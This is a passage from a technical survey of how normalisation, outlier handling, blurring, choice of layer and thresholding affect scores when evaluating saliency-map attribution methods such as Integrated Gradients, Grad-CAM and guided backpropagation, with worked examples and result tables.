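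The shift can also raise a score. The map (1, 1, 3, 1) has a mass accuracy of 0.5, which min-max normalisation raises to a perfect 1.0 by subtracting the minimum, 1, from every value. Nishankar and colleagues avoid most of these problems by taking absolute values first. The lowest value is then usually close to 0, so min-max normalisation does little more than divide by the maximum.

### What one outlier does

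Suppose an image has ten pixels. The four object pixels score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the six background pixels score 0.1 each. The table shows the effect of raising one background score to 9, and then of clipping the map at 0.9. To compute IoU, the evaluator divides the scores by their maximum and keeps pixels above 0.5.

| Map | IoU | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.0 |
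| With the outlier | 0 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| With the outlier, clipped | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Dividing by 9 flattens the rest of the map because of the outlier. Every object pixel ends up at or below 0.1 and falls outside the thresholded region. Clipping corrects most of this here, but it can affect methods differently. If the outlier had been the first object pixel, clipping at the next-highest score would have lowered mass accuracy from 0.95 to 0.83.

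Dividing by the root mean square is much less sensitive to a single pixel than dividing by the maximum. If typical scores have a size of 1 and one pixel has a score of 50, dividing by the maximum makes every other score 50 times smaller. On a map of 50,176 pixels, that outlier raises the root mean square by only about 2%. It has a larger effect on a coarse map, such as a Grad-CAM grid of 196 cells, where it raises the root mean square from about 1 to 3.7.

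Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, recommend dividing scores by their root mean square when distances between maps have to be compared. They prefer it to the standard deviation because a score of zero means "no contribution", while the average score has no particular meaning. They reject dividing by the maximum because the maximum of a normal sample tends to grow with sample size. For independent normal scores, its expected value is about 2.7 standard deviations with 196 cells and 4.2 with 50,176 pixels, so resolution alone can change how faint a map looks.

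They also object that the maximum is an unstable estimate. The problem is modest for normally distributed scores. With 50,176 pixels, the maximum varies by roughly 6% from sample to sample, compared with 0.3% for the root mean square. The objection is much stronger for maps with a few extreme scores, where the highest score may be many times the next highest.

### The dispute over randomised weights

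The longest argument about these choices concerns tests that randomise a network's weights. An evaluator needs a similarity measure to quantify how much a map has changed, and most such measures depend on how the evaluator treats the sign or scale of the map's values.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, re-initialised three networks layer by layer, starting at the output. The networks were Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and two small networks for the handwritten digits of MNIST. On 200 images per dataset, the researchers measured the Spearman rank correlation between the original map and the new one. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change. The correlations for the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients dropped at first, then stayed fairly stable through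 much of the randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that trained and random networks produce similar explanations.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, disagreed. In a reply to the paper, they attributed the result for their method to absolute values and black pixels. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network. Taking absolute values then gives all these pixels the lowest rank in both maps.

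A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let a share z of the pixels be black, and let the other scores be independent random numbers. On a rank scale from 0 to 1, the black pixels share the rank z/2 and the rest average (1 + z)/2. The gap between the two groups is one half, and it gives the ranks of the two maps a covariance of z(1 − z)/4. The variance of the ranks in each map is that same amount plus (1 − z)³/12, so the correlation is

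ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

The correlation is 0.86 for z = 0.5 and 0.98 for z = 0.8, which is about the share of black pixels in an MNIST image. Two unrelated maps therefore look almost identical. If the scores are signed and the positive and negative ones balance, the black pixels fall in the middle of the ranking, so the gap and the correlation disappear.

Sundararajan and Taly confirmed this on 50 MNIST images. The correlation stayed near 1 with absolute values but fell to 0 with signed values. When they used absolute values on only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply and then levelled off at around 0.4. It levelled off there because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying the same image by two random vectors gave a similar average correlation of 0.424.

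Sundararajan and Taly also blamed absolute values for the visual similarity, because a signed display shows parts of a digit "8" flipping from positive to negative. Their own pictures stretch each map from its minimum to its maximum, which hides the fall in the sum of the scores towards 0 as the network lost its original prediction. Any of the rescalings above would hide it too. The experiment covers one method on one very sparse dataset, and they do not claim that it shows Integrated Gradients to be trustworthy.

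The expanded study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported the rank correlation both with and without absolute values. On Inception v3, the signed correlation for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients kept a substantial correlation, and the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps. SSIM, an index of image similarity that compares local averages, variances and covariances, also stayed high for these two methods. Absolute values can't be the whole explanation, because Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM on signed maps for ImageNet. Multiplying by the input also matters, since an image multiplied by random numbers still looks something like the original.

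They ultimately concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, and that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure.

### Noise as a way to pass

Binder and colleagues argued against ranking methods by how much their maps change under randomisation. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0), and divided every map by its root mean square. Maps from guided backpropagation and LRP changed less under randomisation than maps from the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed those three methods in an occlusion test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies.

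Part of their explanation is that noise lowers similarity. If A and B are maps with a root mean square of 1, their mean squared difference is

mean of (A − B)² = 2 − 2 × mean of AB

Two maps of independent noise around zero have an average product of 0, so their difference is 2. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the experiment, but random maps that don't depend on the network would do equally well. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for SSIM and the Spearman correlation, so better normalisation can't solve this problem.

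Noise can also hide which method responds more to the weights. Suppose one method has noise-free maps whose correlation after randomisation is 0.5. Another method's signal has a correlation of 0.8, but half of the mean square of each of its maps is independent noise, which lowers the measured correlation to 0.4. The second method gets the better score even though its signal changed less. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) gives a possible reason to expect such noise, which is that random weights make the network's function less smooth.

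Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising a network from the output down leaves much of its behaviour intact. The lower layers still detect the same features, and strong features tend to stay dominant. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. By their theorem, the probability that the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group is at most about 3%. So an accurate map should keep some of its structure. They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that do.

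*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proposed two repairs to the test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported fuller results. The smooth version of the test averages 50 maps from noisy copies of the input before making the comparison. This made gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

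The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's scores into the bins of a histogram, computes the histogram's entropy ξ, and reports the relative rise after full randomisation:

(ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

Under this score, guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. That may partly reflect the opposite bias, because the entropy of a map that is noisy from the start is already high and can't rise much. If the bins run from the lowest attribution value to the highest, an outlier can also push nearly all the other pixels into one bin, the same weakness that min-max normalisation has.

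Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of all three versions by adding small and large disturbances to the inputs and the weights. A perfect test would score 1. In 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, the efficient version scored highest nine times, the smooth version seven times and the original never. But all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and some differences were tiny (0.651, 0.649 and 0.650 in one case).

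The table summarises how the verdicts changed.

| Study | Comparison of maps | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, first paper | Rank correlation of absolute values | Drops, then stays similar | No change | Drops, then stays similar |
| Sundararajan and Taly | Signed rank correlation | Not tested | Not tested | Falls to 0 |
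| Adebayo and colleagues, expanded study | Signed and absolute rank correlation, SSIM | Passes | Fails | Depends on the measure |
| Binder and colleagues | SSIM and squared difference after division by the root mean square | Changes more, but does worse under occlusion | Changes less, but does better under occlusion | Changes more, but does worse under occlusion |
| Hedström and colleagues | Rise in entropy | Passes | Passes, and ranks above the plain gradient | Passes |

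The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the check, because they highlighted that object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one. The weak response of guided backpropagation to randomisation on ordinary ImageNet networks is still evidence against it, but the size of the plain gradient's lead is only weak evidence of which method explains a network better.

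It is unclear how Adebayo and colleagues originally normalised their maps. They write that they scaled them to the range from −1 to 1, which Binder and colleagues describe as dividing by the largest absolute value, and Hedström and colleagues as using the minimum and maximum. For the map (−1, 0, 3), division gives (−0.33, 0, 1), while stretching the minimum to −1 and the maximum to 1 gives (−1, −0.5, 1). Taking absolute values after the second method makes the first and last pixels equal and gives 0.5 to the middle pixel, which had no attribution. Researchers still use the disputed measure. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an absolute rank correlation for its new model, along with an absolute Pearson correlation that indicates greater similarity.

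### Correcting for segment length

Some methods score groups of features, and the evaluator then has to divide each group's score among its members. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, studied this problem for SHAP. Computing SHAP for every time point is slow, so researchers cut the series into segments and compute one value for each. The usual practice gives every point its segment's full value φ(S). Papadeas and colleagues divide by the segment's length instead:

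φ(point) = φ(S) / |S|

The point scores then add up to the segment's value. Without the correction, they add up to |S| times that value.

Unlike the rescalings above, this one can change the order of points within an input, because it divides different points by different numbers. Suppose a segment of 10 points has a value of 0.3 and a segment of 60 points has a value of 0.6. The long segment's points rank first before the correction, at 0.6 against 0.3, but the short segment's points rank first after it, at 0.03 against 0.01.

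Papadeas and colleagues tested eight ways of segmenting the series on five datasets with four classifiers. The correction improved scores in the large majority of cases, most clearly for algorithms that produced very uneven segments. It made practically no difference for equal segments, because dividing every attribution score by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Comparing segmentation algorithms without the correction therefore puts those that produce uneven segments at a disadvantage.

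The gains are also expected from the design of the tests. Each step replaces a given number of time points, so if contributions add up, the output falls fastest when points from the segments with the highest contribution per point are replaced first. This supports using the correction in such tests, but it doesn't show that the evidence is spread evenly across each segment. A short spike inside a long segment would get a low score at every point.

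### Normalising the test score

Evaluators can also normalise the result of a test. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in a model's output during a deletion test with d features:

AOPC = (1/d) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)]

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found in *Normalized AOPC* that AOPC varies so much with the model that comparing it across models can lead to false conclusions. This happens because each model has its own lowest and highest possible score. In an additive model whose three features contribute 3, 2 and 1, removing them in the best order gives cumulative falls in the output of 3, 5 and 6, an average of 4.67. The worst order gives 1, 3 and 6, an average of 3.33. In a second model, where each of the three features contributes 2, every order scores 4. The worst explanation of the second model therefore scores higher than the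 worst explanation of the first, even though the order of removal makes no difference in the second model.

Normalised AOPC takes these limits into account. With L for the lowest score that any order can reach and U for the highest, min-max normalisation of the score gives

(AOPC − L) / (U − L)

Edin and colleagues report that their normalisation can radically change results, which calls the conclusions of earlier studies into question. Normalisation can even reverse the order of two models. For example, if one model scores 0.40 with limits of 0.30 and 0.90, and another scores 0.30 with limits of 0.10 and 0.35, their normalised scores are 0.17 and 0.80.

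Normalisation has a more limited effect on comparisons of methods. It can't change their order on one input and one model, because all methods then have the same limits. It can change the order when the evaluator averages over inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Suppose the limits are 0 and 0.8 on one text and 0 and 0.1 on another. Method A scores 0.60 and 0.02, and method B scores 0.50 and 0.09. A has the higher raw average, at 0.31 against 0.295, but B has the higher normalised average, at 0.76 against 0.475.

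Whether B should win depends on whether the second text should count as much as the first. When the order of removal hardly affects the output, U − L is tiny and dividing by it magnifies small differences. In the additive model with equal contributions, the normalised score is 0 divided by 0. The limits also take a lot of computation to find. A computer can check all 1,024 subsets of a ten-word text, but a 50-word text has about 10¹⁵, so an evaluator has to approximate the limits with a search that may miss the best and worst orders.

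## Smoothing, resizing and the choice of layer

Many evaluators blur an attribution map before scoring it, or enlarge a coarse map to the size of the image. Both steps make a pixel's final attribution depend partly on its neighbours. The choice of network layer also matters, because maps computed at late layers are coarse from the start.

### Blurring a map and averaging over noise

Spatial smoothing replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. With a Gaussian kernel G, whose weights add up to 1 and shrink with distance, the new score at pixel p is

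φ̃(p) = Σ_q G(p − q) · φ(q)

This needs only the finished map. SmoothGrad never mixes neighbouring pixels. It averages the scores of the same pixel over N noisy copies of the image:

φ̄(p) = (1/N) Σₙ φ(p; x + noiseₙ)

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for averaging over noise, which is that the gradient of a ReLU network can differ sharply between two images that look the same to a person and that the network classifies the same way. The paper recommends averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the image, with noise of 5% to 20% of the pixel range.

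A linear model illustrates how SmoothGrad differs from blurring. The model's gradient is the same for every input, so SmoothGrad returns the plain gradient however much noise it adds, but a blur still mixes the scores of neighbouring pixels.

In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024), smoothing means averaging over noisy inputs rather than blurring the map. The paper compares maps from two networks trained on different images and finds that averaging makes their plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps more similar. The networks' Grad-CAM maps had a high SSIM even without averaging because they consist of a few large blocks, but their highest-scoring pixels overlapped only modestly. A high SSIM can therefore make coarse maps look more stable than they are.

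### How smooth Grad-CAM is to begin with

On a 224-by-224 image, each cell of Grad-CAM's 14-by-14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. Evaluators usually enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation. Along one row, a pixel that lies a fraction t of the way from a cell centre with value a to the next centre with value b gets

(1 − t)·a + t·b

This resizing spreads each cell's value over a triangle that extends 16 pixels in each direction and has a standard deviation of 16/√6, or about 6.5 pixels. Grad-CAM maps are therefore smooth even without added blurring. Each cell also draws on a much wider area of the image through the convolutional layers.

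The same thing happens with vision transformers. *DAVE* (2026) compares attribution methods on GridPG, including LeGrad and the method of Chefer and colleagues, which both produce one score per image patch. It enlarges these patch-level maps by bilinear interpolation and compares their GridPG scores with those of pixel-level maps, such as those from Integrated Gradients.

*FAME* (2026), which explains face recognition among other tasks, blurs its finer maps to make them more comparable with those of the Grad-CAM family. With a small blurring kernel the maps stay noisy, with a moderate one they highlight the nose, mouth and cheeks, and with a large one they highlight almost the whole face. The paper concludes that blurring removes artefacts without changing the basic explanation, but it bases this on how the maps of a single face look.

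Applying the same blur to every method's maps does not make them equally smooth. Variances add when one blur follows another, so a Gaussian blur of 4 pixels increases the total blur of a Grad-CAM map from about 6.5 to 7.7 pixels, and that of a pixel-level map from 0 to 4.

### Positive and negative scores cancel

Blurring can change a score greatly when neighbouring pixels have attributions of opposite sign. Suppose a grid has two cells, the target with pixel attributions (3, −2, 3, −2) and the other with (2, −2, 2, −2). The target's share of the positive attribution is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns the target cell into (0.5, 0.5) and the other cell into (0, 0), which raises the share to 1.0.

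This averaging can reverse a ranking of methods. A second method might give 4 to every pixel in the target cell and 1 to every pixel in the other cell. It would score 0.8 with or without the averaging, so it would beat the first method on the raw maps and lose to it on the smoothed ones.

Cancellation can also lower a score. With (3, −4, 3, −4) in the target cell and (1, 0, 1, 0) in the other, the share falls from 0.75 to 0. A wide blur in effect shows where the positive scores outweigh the negative ones instead of where the positive scores are.

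Blurring a map without negative values can only move its attribution around, because there are no opposite signs to cancel. If the evaluator takes the positive part before averaging the pairs in the first example, the share stays at 0.6. This fits a result from *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025), which uses a language model's attention to locate objects described in words. Attention weights are never negative, and leaving out the Gaussian blur lowered performance by only 1.9% compared with the best setting.

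The brain-scan pipeline in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* also avoids cancellation, because it takes absolute values before blurring. The blur is meant to reduce the penalty for attribution just outside the true region, but it spreads attribution out of the region too, which lowers the mass accuracy of a map that was entirely inside it. The pipeline partly offsets this by widening the region by 2 millimetres.

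### Grid tests with impossible attributions

The main experiments on smoothing are in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) and its extended 2023 version. The first version uses VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the second adds larger networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152.

For GridPG, the researchers tiled four ImageNet photos of different classes into a grid of 448 by 448 pixels. They used only photos that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. With A⁺(p) for the positive part of the attribution at pixel p, the score for cell i is

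Lᵢ = Σ_{p in cell i} A⁺(p) / Σ_{p in the whole grid} A⁺(p)

In GridPG, all four photos can affect every logit. DiFull passes each photo through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head, so any attribution outside the cell connected to the explained logit is an error. Two opposite corners of the grid hold photos of the same class, which exposes methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

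Different methods did well on the two tests. On GridPG, maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the input layer were so noisy that positive attribution was almost as likely to be outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM at the final layer did well. On DiFull, the gradient-based methods were nearly perfect, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photo is exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid, so it highlighted both photos of the repeated class.

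The extended version also tests LRP, which did well on GridPG at every layer when it passed on only positive contributions. It scored poorly at the input when the rule gave positive contributions little or no extra weight. Rao and colleagues also added a layer that left the network's output unchanged but moved nearly all of LRP's attribution into disconnected cells. A high score for LRP may therefore depend on how the network is implemented.

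### What smoothing did to the scores

Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps with Gaussian kernels that were K pixels wide and had a standard deviation of K/4. Integrated Gradients scored higher on GridPG as the kernel grew. On VGG19 with K = 257, smoothed Integrated Gradients at the input layer beat Grad-CAM at the final layer, even though explaining the whole network is harder.

This blur is very strong. Its standard deviation is 64 pixels, about ten times that of the interpolation on VGG19, and its kernel is wider than a 224-pixel grid cell. The result shows that Integrated Gradients can identify the right photo, but not that it can find the right details within that photo.

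DiFull scores fell slightly because the blur leaked attribution into neighbouring cells. If a map spreads its attribution evenly over the correct cell, a blur with K = 257 would lower its DiFull score from 1.0 to about 0.8, and K = 129 would lower it to about 0.9. Maps that concentrate on an object in the middle of the cell lose less. This leakage is a real error, since the network could not have used the pixels in the neighbouring cells.

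Gradient times input improved for the VGG networks, but not consistently for networks with batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the values passed between layers. The researchers also measured whether a smoothed method did well on the same grids as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's GridPG scores at the input and Grad-CAM's scores at the final layer.

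| Network | Batch normalisation | Method | No blur | K = 33 | K = 65 | K = 129 | K = 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | No | Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| VGG19 | No | Integrated Gradients | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
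| VGG11 | No | Gradient × input | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| VGG19 | No | Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | Gradient × input | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | Gradient × input | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

These correlations compare scores, not maps, so a high value means only that two methods score well and badly on the same grids. Agreement peaks at K = 129 or below in every row. The width that gives the best GridPG score may therefore not be the one that gives the closest agreement with Grad-CAM.

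### Why batch normalisation matters

Rao and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in the neighbourhood of any input:

z(c) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂z(c)/∂xᵢ + b(x)

Here b(x) is the combined effect of the network's bias terms, so the gradient-times-input scores sum to the logit apart from b(x). If each part of the network responds mainly to a small area of the image, summing the scores in a window of that size gives the area's contribution to the logit. A Gaussian blur does roughly this, which would explain why it helps.

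Batch normalisation centres the values around zero, so the signs of the next layer's inputs become more or less random. Rao and colleagues argue that the contributions then have random signs too, and that the biases carry the information about which contributions support the class. Gradient times input leaves the biases out, so averaging its scores cannot recover that information. To test this explanation, they repeated the experiment on VGG networks with batch normalisation, and the systematic improvement disappeared. This is good evidence for the explanation because the rest of the architecture stayed the same.

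They do not explain why Integrated Gradients still improves on these networks. A likely reason is completeness, since the method's scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input, including any change in b(x).

### Comparison with SmoothGrad

On VGG11 and ResNet-18, Rao and colleagues compared a blur with K = 129 to SmoothGrad, using the best noise level between 1% and 30%. The blur gave much better GridPG scores, except for gradient times input on ResNet-18. It also needs only one attribution map, whereas SmoothGrad needed 15, one for each noisy copy of the input. The comparison is slightly unfair to SmoothGrad, which usually uses 50 copies. However, more copies would not make the attributions of neighbouring pixels cancel.

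Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found that the two kinds of smoothing work well together. They filtered fine detail out of the gradient, choosing the cut-off separately for each method and network. They did not filter Grad-CAM or RISE. The table shows their results on a ResNet-50. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, and higher is better.

| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
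|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

SmoothGrad adds 0.05 to the plain gradient's score, and the filter adds another 0.14, moving SmoothGrad from well behind Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation to ahead of both. Filtering the gradient before computing the explanation helped more than filtering the finished map.

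### Comparing methods at the same layer

Any method can explain just the later part of a network. The evaluator splits the network in two, treats the first part as fixed preprocessing, and computes attributions for the values that enter the second part. Rao and colleagues did this at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer, and enlarged the coarser maps by interpolation.

At the final layer, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM on GridPG. Across seven networks, both gradient methods improved steadily with depth, whereas Grad-CAM did poorly except near the output. The large gap between Grad-CAM and the gradient methods in ordinary benchmarks therefore comes mostly from applying them at different layers.

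For some networks, simple algebra predicts this result. In a ResNet, the final convolutional layer feeds into an average over all N positions and then a linear classifier. With aₖ(p) for the value of feature map k at position p, and wₖ for its weight in the classifier, the logit is

z(c) = b + (1/N) Σ_p Σₖ wₖ · aₖ(p)

The gradient with respect to aₖ(p) is wₖ/N at every position, so gradient times input, summed over the feature maps, gives position p a score of (1/N) Σₖ wₖ·aₖ(p). Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same score, and so does Grad-CAM before its ReLU. Because GridPG ignores negative scores, the three methods' results can differ only slightly, through interpolation. Their agreement on ResNets therefore doesn't show that they agree elsewhere. On VGG networks, several nonlinear layers follow the last convolution, so the similar scores there are an empirical result.

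Comparing methods at the same layer is fair, but it changes what they explain. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which attributions at the input cover the whole network and show fine detail but localise poorly, while those at the final layer localise well but explain only a small part of the computation.

### Better explanations or a better fit to the test

On a two-by-two grid, a map of pure noise that favours no cell has an expected GridPG score of 0.25. Blurring the map does not change this, because each cell is still equally likely to have the most positive attribution. Smoothing therefore cannot turn such noise into a high average score. When smoothed Integrated Gradients scores well, positive attribution must outweigh negative attribution in the correct cell. GridPG is still an easy test for a blurred map, since the score does not depend on where in a cell the attribution falls.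 Gairola and colleagues found that GridPG scores also depend on how the classifier was trained.

Muzellec and colleagues make the best case that blurring removes noise rather than information. They traced much of the fine detail in gradients to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the gradient reaches only that value's position. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced the detail. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, so the detail can't come entirely from what the network learned. The blurred gradient also predicted how the output responds to a small change in the image almost as well as the original did.

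Caution is still needed, because the fine detail is part of the true gradient, and changing exactly those pixels would alter the output. Muzellec and colleagues also chose the cut-off that maximised the insertion and deletion score, with no filtering as one of the options, so the filter was unlikely to lower that score on average. However, they used separate images for the final results.

Tests can also give higher scores to maps with a certain level of detail, regardless of the model. µFidelity scores, which measure how well attribution correlates with the fall in output when random sets of pixels are replaced, hardly changed after filtering. Muzellec and colleagues found that random maps score higher on µFidelity when they contain more fine detail.

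Overlap tests can have the opposite bias. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested maps for a transformer-based detector of AI-generated photos in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They used average precision to measure how well each map ranked the edited pixels above the rest in 200 photos with a local AI edit. A smooth blob in the centre of the image, identical for every photo and unrelated to the detector, scored 0.462, compared with 0.180 for Integrated Gradients and 0.170 for random noise. In a deletion test, Integrated Gradients clearly beat random noise, but the blob did not.

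The blob is both centred and smooth, so this result does not show how much smoothness alone contributes. *READ* (2026) also reports substantial localisation scores for a fixed centre map on video.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, because it tests a form of LRP with and without averaging over 50 transformed copies of the image. The averaging removes the grid pattern left by the transformer's patches. It improved both overlap scores, raising the Pointing Game score from 0.724 to 0.761 and the share of top-scoring pixels inside the object from 0.699 to 0.752. But it worsened the deletion score over the first 20% of pixels from 6.97 to 7.72 (lower is better), a decline that the overlap tests alone would have missed.

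The same paper shows how coarse regions can raise a method's score. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that scored 80 patches of similar pixels, led the Pointing Game with 0.961. All the pixels in its top patch tied for first place, and the test counted a hit if any of them lay inside the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from the patch, KernelSHAP fell below the 0.855 scored by the averaged version of their own method.

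Results from convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped less on a vision transformer, which fits their view that max-pooling is a main source of the noise.

### Controls for smoothing

The most useful control is to blur every method's attribution maps over the same range of widths, from no blur to about the size of the target, and plot each method's score against the width. A single width is hard to defend because Muzellec and colleagues found that the best cut-off varied with both the method and the network. If the ranking of two methods changes with the width, the evaluator should report the widths at which each ranks higher. An evaluator who wants one score per method can choose the width on one set of images and report the score on another.

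Grad-CAM maps should go through the same blurs, though narrow ones will barely change them. It is also worth summing each method's signed scores within the cells of the coarsest grid in the comparison, then enlarging all the maps in the same way. This removes the difference in resolution but loses fine detail, so the results should supplement the pixel-level scores.

The second control is a random map that goes through the same steps as the real ones, including the absolute value, the blur and the treatment of the image's edges. The edge treatment matters because many blurring routines treat everything outside the image as zero. If the random map has no negative values, a wide blur then leaves pixels at the edge with about half the score of those in the centre, and pixels in the corners with about a quarter. The result is a centre blob much like the one that beat Integrated Gradients above.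 Reflecting the image at its edges avoids this.

The evaluator should create many blurred random maps, because a wide blur leaves only a few independent patches in each one, so scores vary widely from map to map. On GridPG, their mean score should stay near 0.25, and a clear departure would suggest a fault in the pipeline. On tests with marked objects, the mean may rise as the blur widens, in which case a method's lead over the random maps at the same blur width is more informative than its raw score.

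Running DiFull at each smoothing width helps set an upper limit on the width, since it measures how much attribution the blur has moved to places that cannot have affected the output. A width is easy to justify if it raises GridPG by 0.3 and lowers DiFull by 0.02, but not if it lowers DiFull by as much as it raises GridPG.

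## Thresholds, peaks and whole-map scores

Some tests need a region, meaning a set of pixels that the method marks as important, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold. Others use either the highest-scoring pixel alone or the scores of all the pixels.

### Turning a map into a region

Evaluators commonly keep one of these sets of pixels:

- those above a fixed value, such as 0.5, after min-max normalisation
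- a fixed share of the image, such as the top 20%
- as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the true region has
- those above some multiple of the map's mean

Suppose an object covers the first four of ten pixels. Method A gives these pixels 1, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3, and gives the background 0. Method B gives them 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55, but also gives one background pixel 0.7. The table shows the IoU of each region with the object.

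| Pixels kept | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Above 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Top 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As many as the object has | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Above the mean | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Map A ranks every object pixel above the background, but only one of its pixels exceeds 0.5. A high fixed threshold therefore favours methods with flat maps, and a low one favours methods with a few sharp peaks.

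Keeping a fixed share of pixels removes this difference because it selects the same number from every map. It also limits the score. If the evaluator keeps 20% of the image and the object covers 5%, even a perfect map gets an IoU of only 0.25. The rule suits images whose objects cover about the share it keeps, and it tends to give methods similar scores on the rest.

Keeping as many pixels as the object has is the rule behind rank accuracy. If a share r of the K selected pixels lies in the object, the overlap is rK and the combined area is 2K − rK, so

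IoU = r / (2 − r)

This rule favours methods that rank the object's pixels highest, even if those pixels score barely above the background. It penalises coarse maps when the object is smaller than a grid cell. It also requires the object's outline, so nobody could use it to find an object that hasn't already been outlined.

The choice of rule affects real rankings too. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) compares three rules on about 50,000 ImageNet photos, using separate images to choose the best cut-off for each method. One of the rules keeps the highest-scoring pixels that together hold a given share of the map's total. The table gives the percentage of photos on which a box around the selected pixels had an IoU below 0.5 with the true box. Mask is the paper's own method, which looks for the smallest region that, when blurred, makes the network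 stop recognizing the class. Excitation backpropagation is related to LRP.

| Method | Fixed value | Share of the total | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |
| Plain gradient | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Occlusion | 51.2 | 49.4 | 48.6 |

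Guided backpropagation is 2.1 points worse than Grad-CAM when the threshold is a fixed value and 5.5 points better when it is a multiple of the mean. Its best fixed value was 0.05, compared with 0.30 for Grad-CAM, so a shared fixed threshold would have suited at most one of them. The search used steps of 0.05, so 0.05 was the lowest possible value above zero, and a finer search might have helped guided backpropagation.

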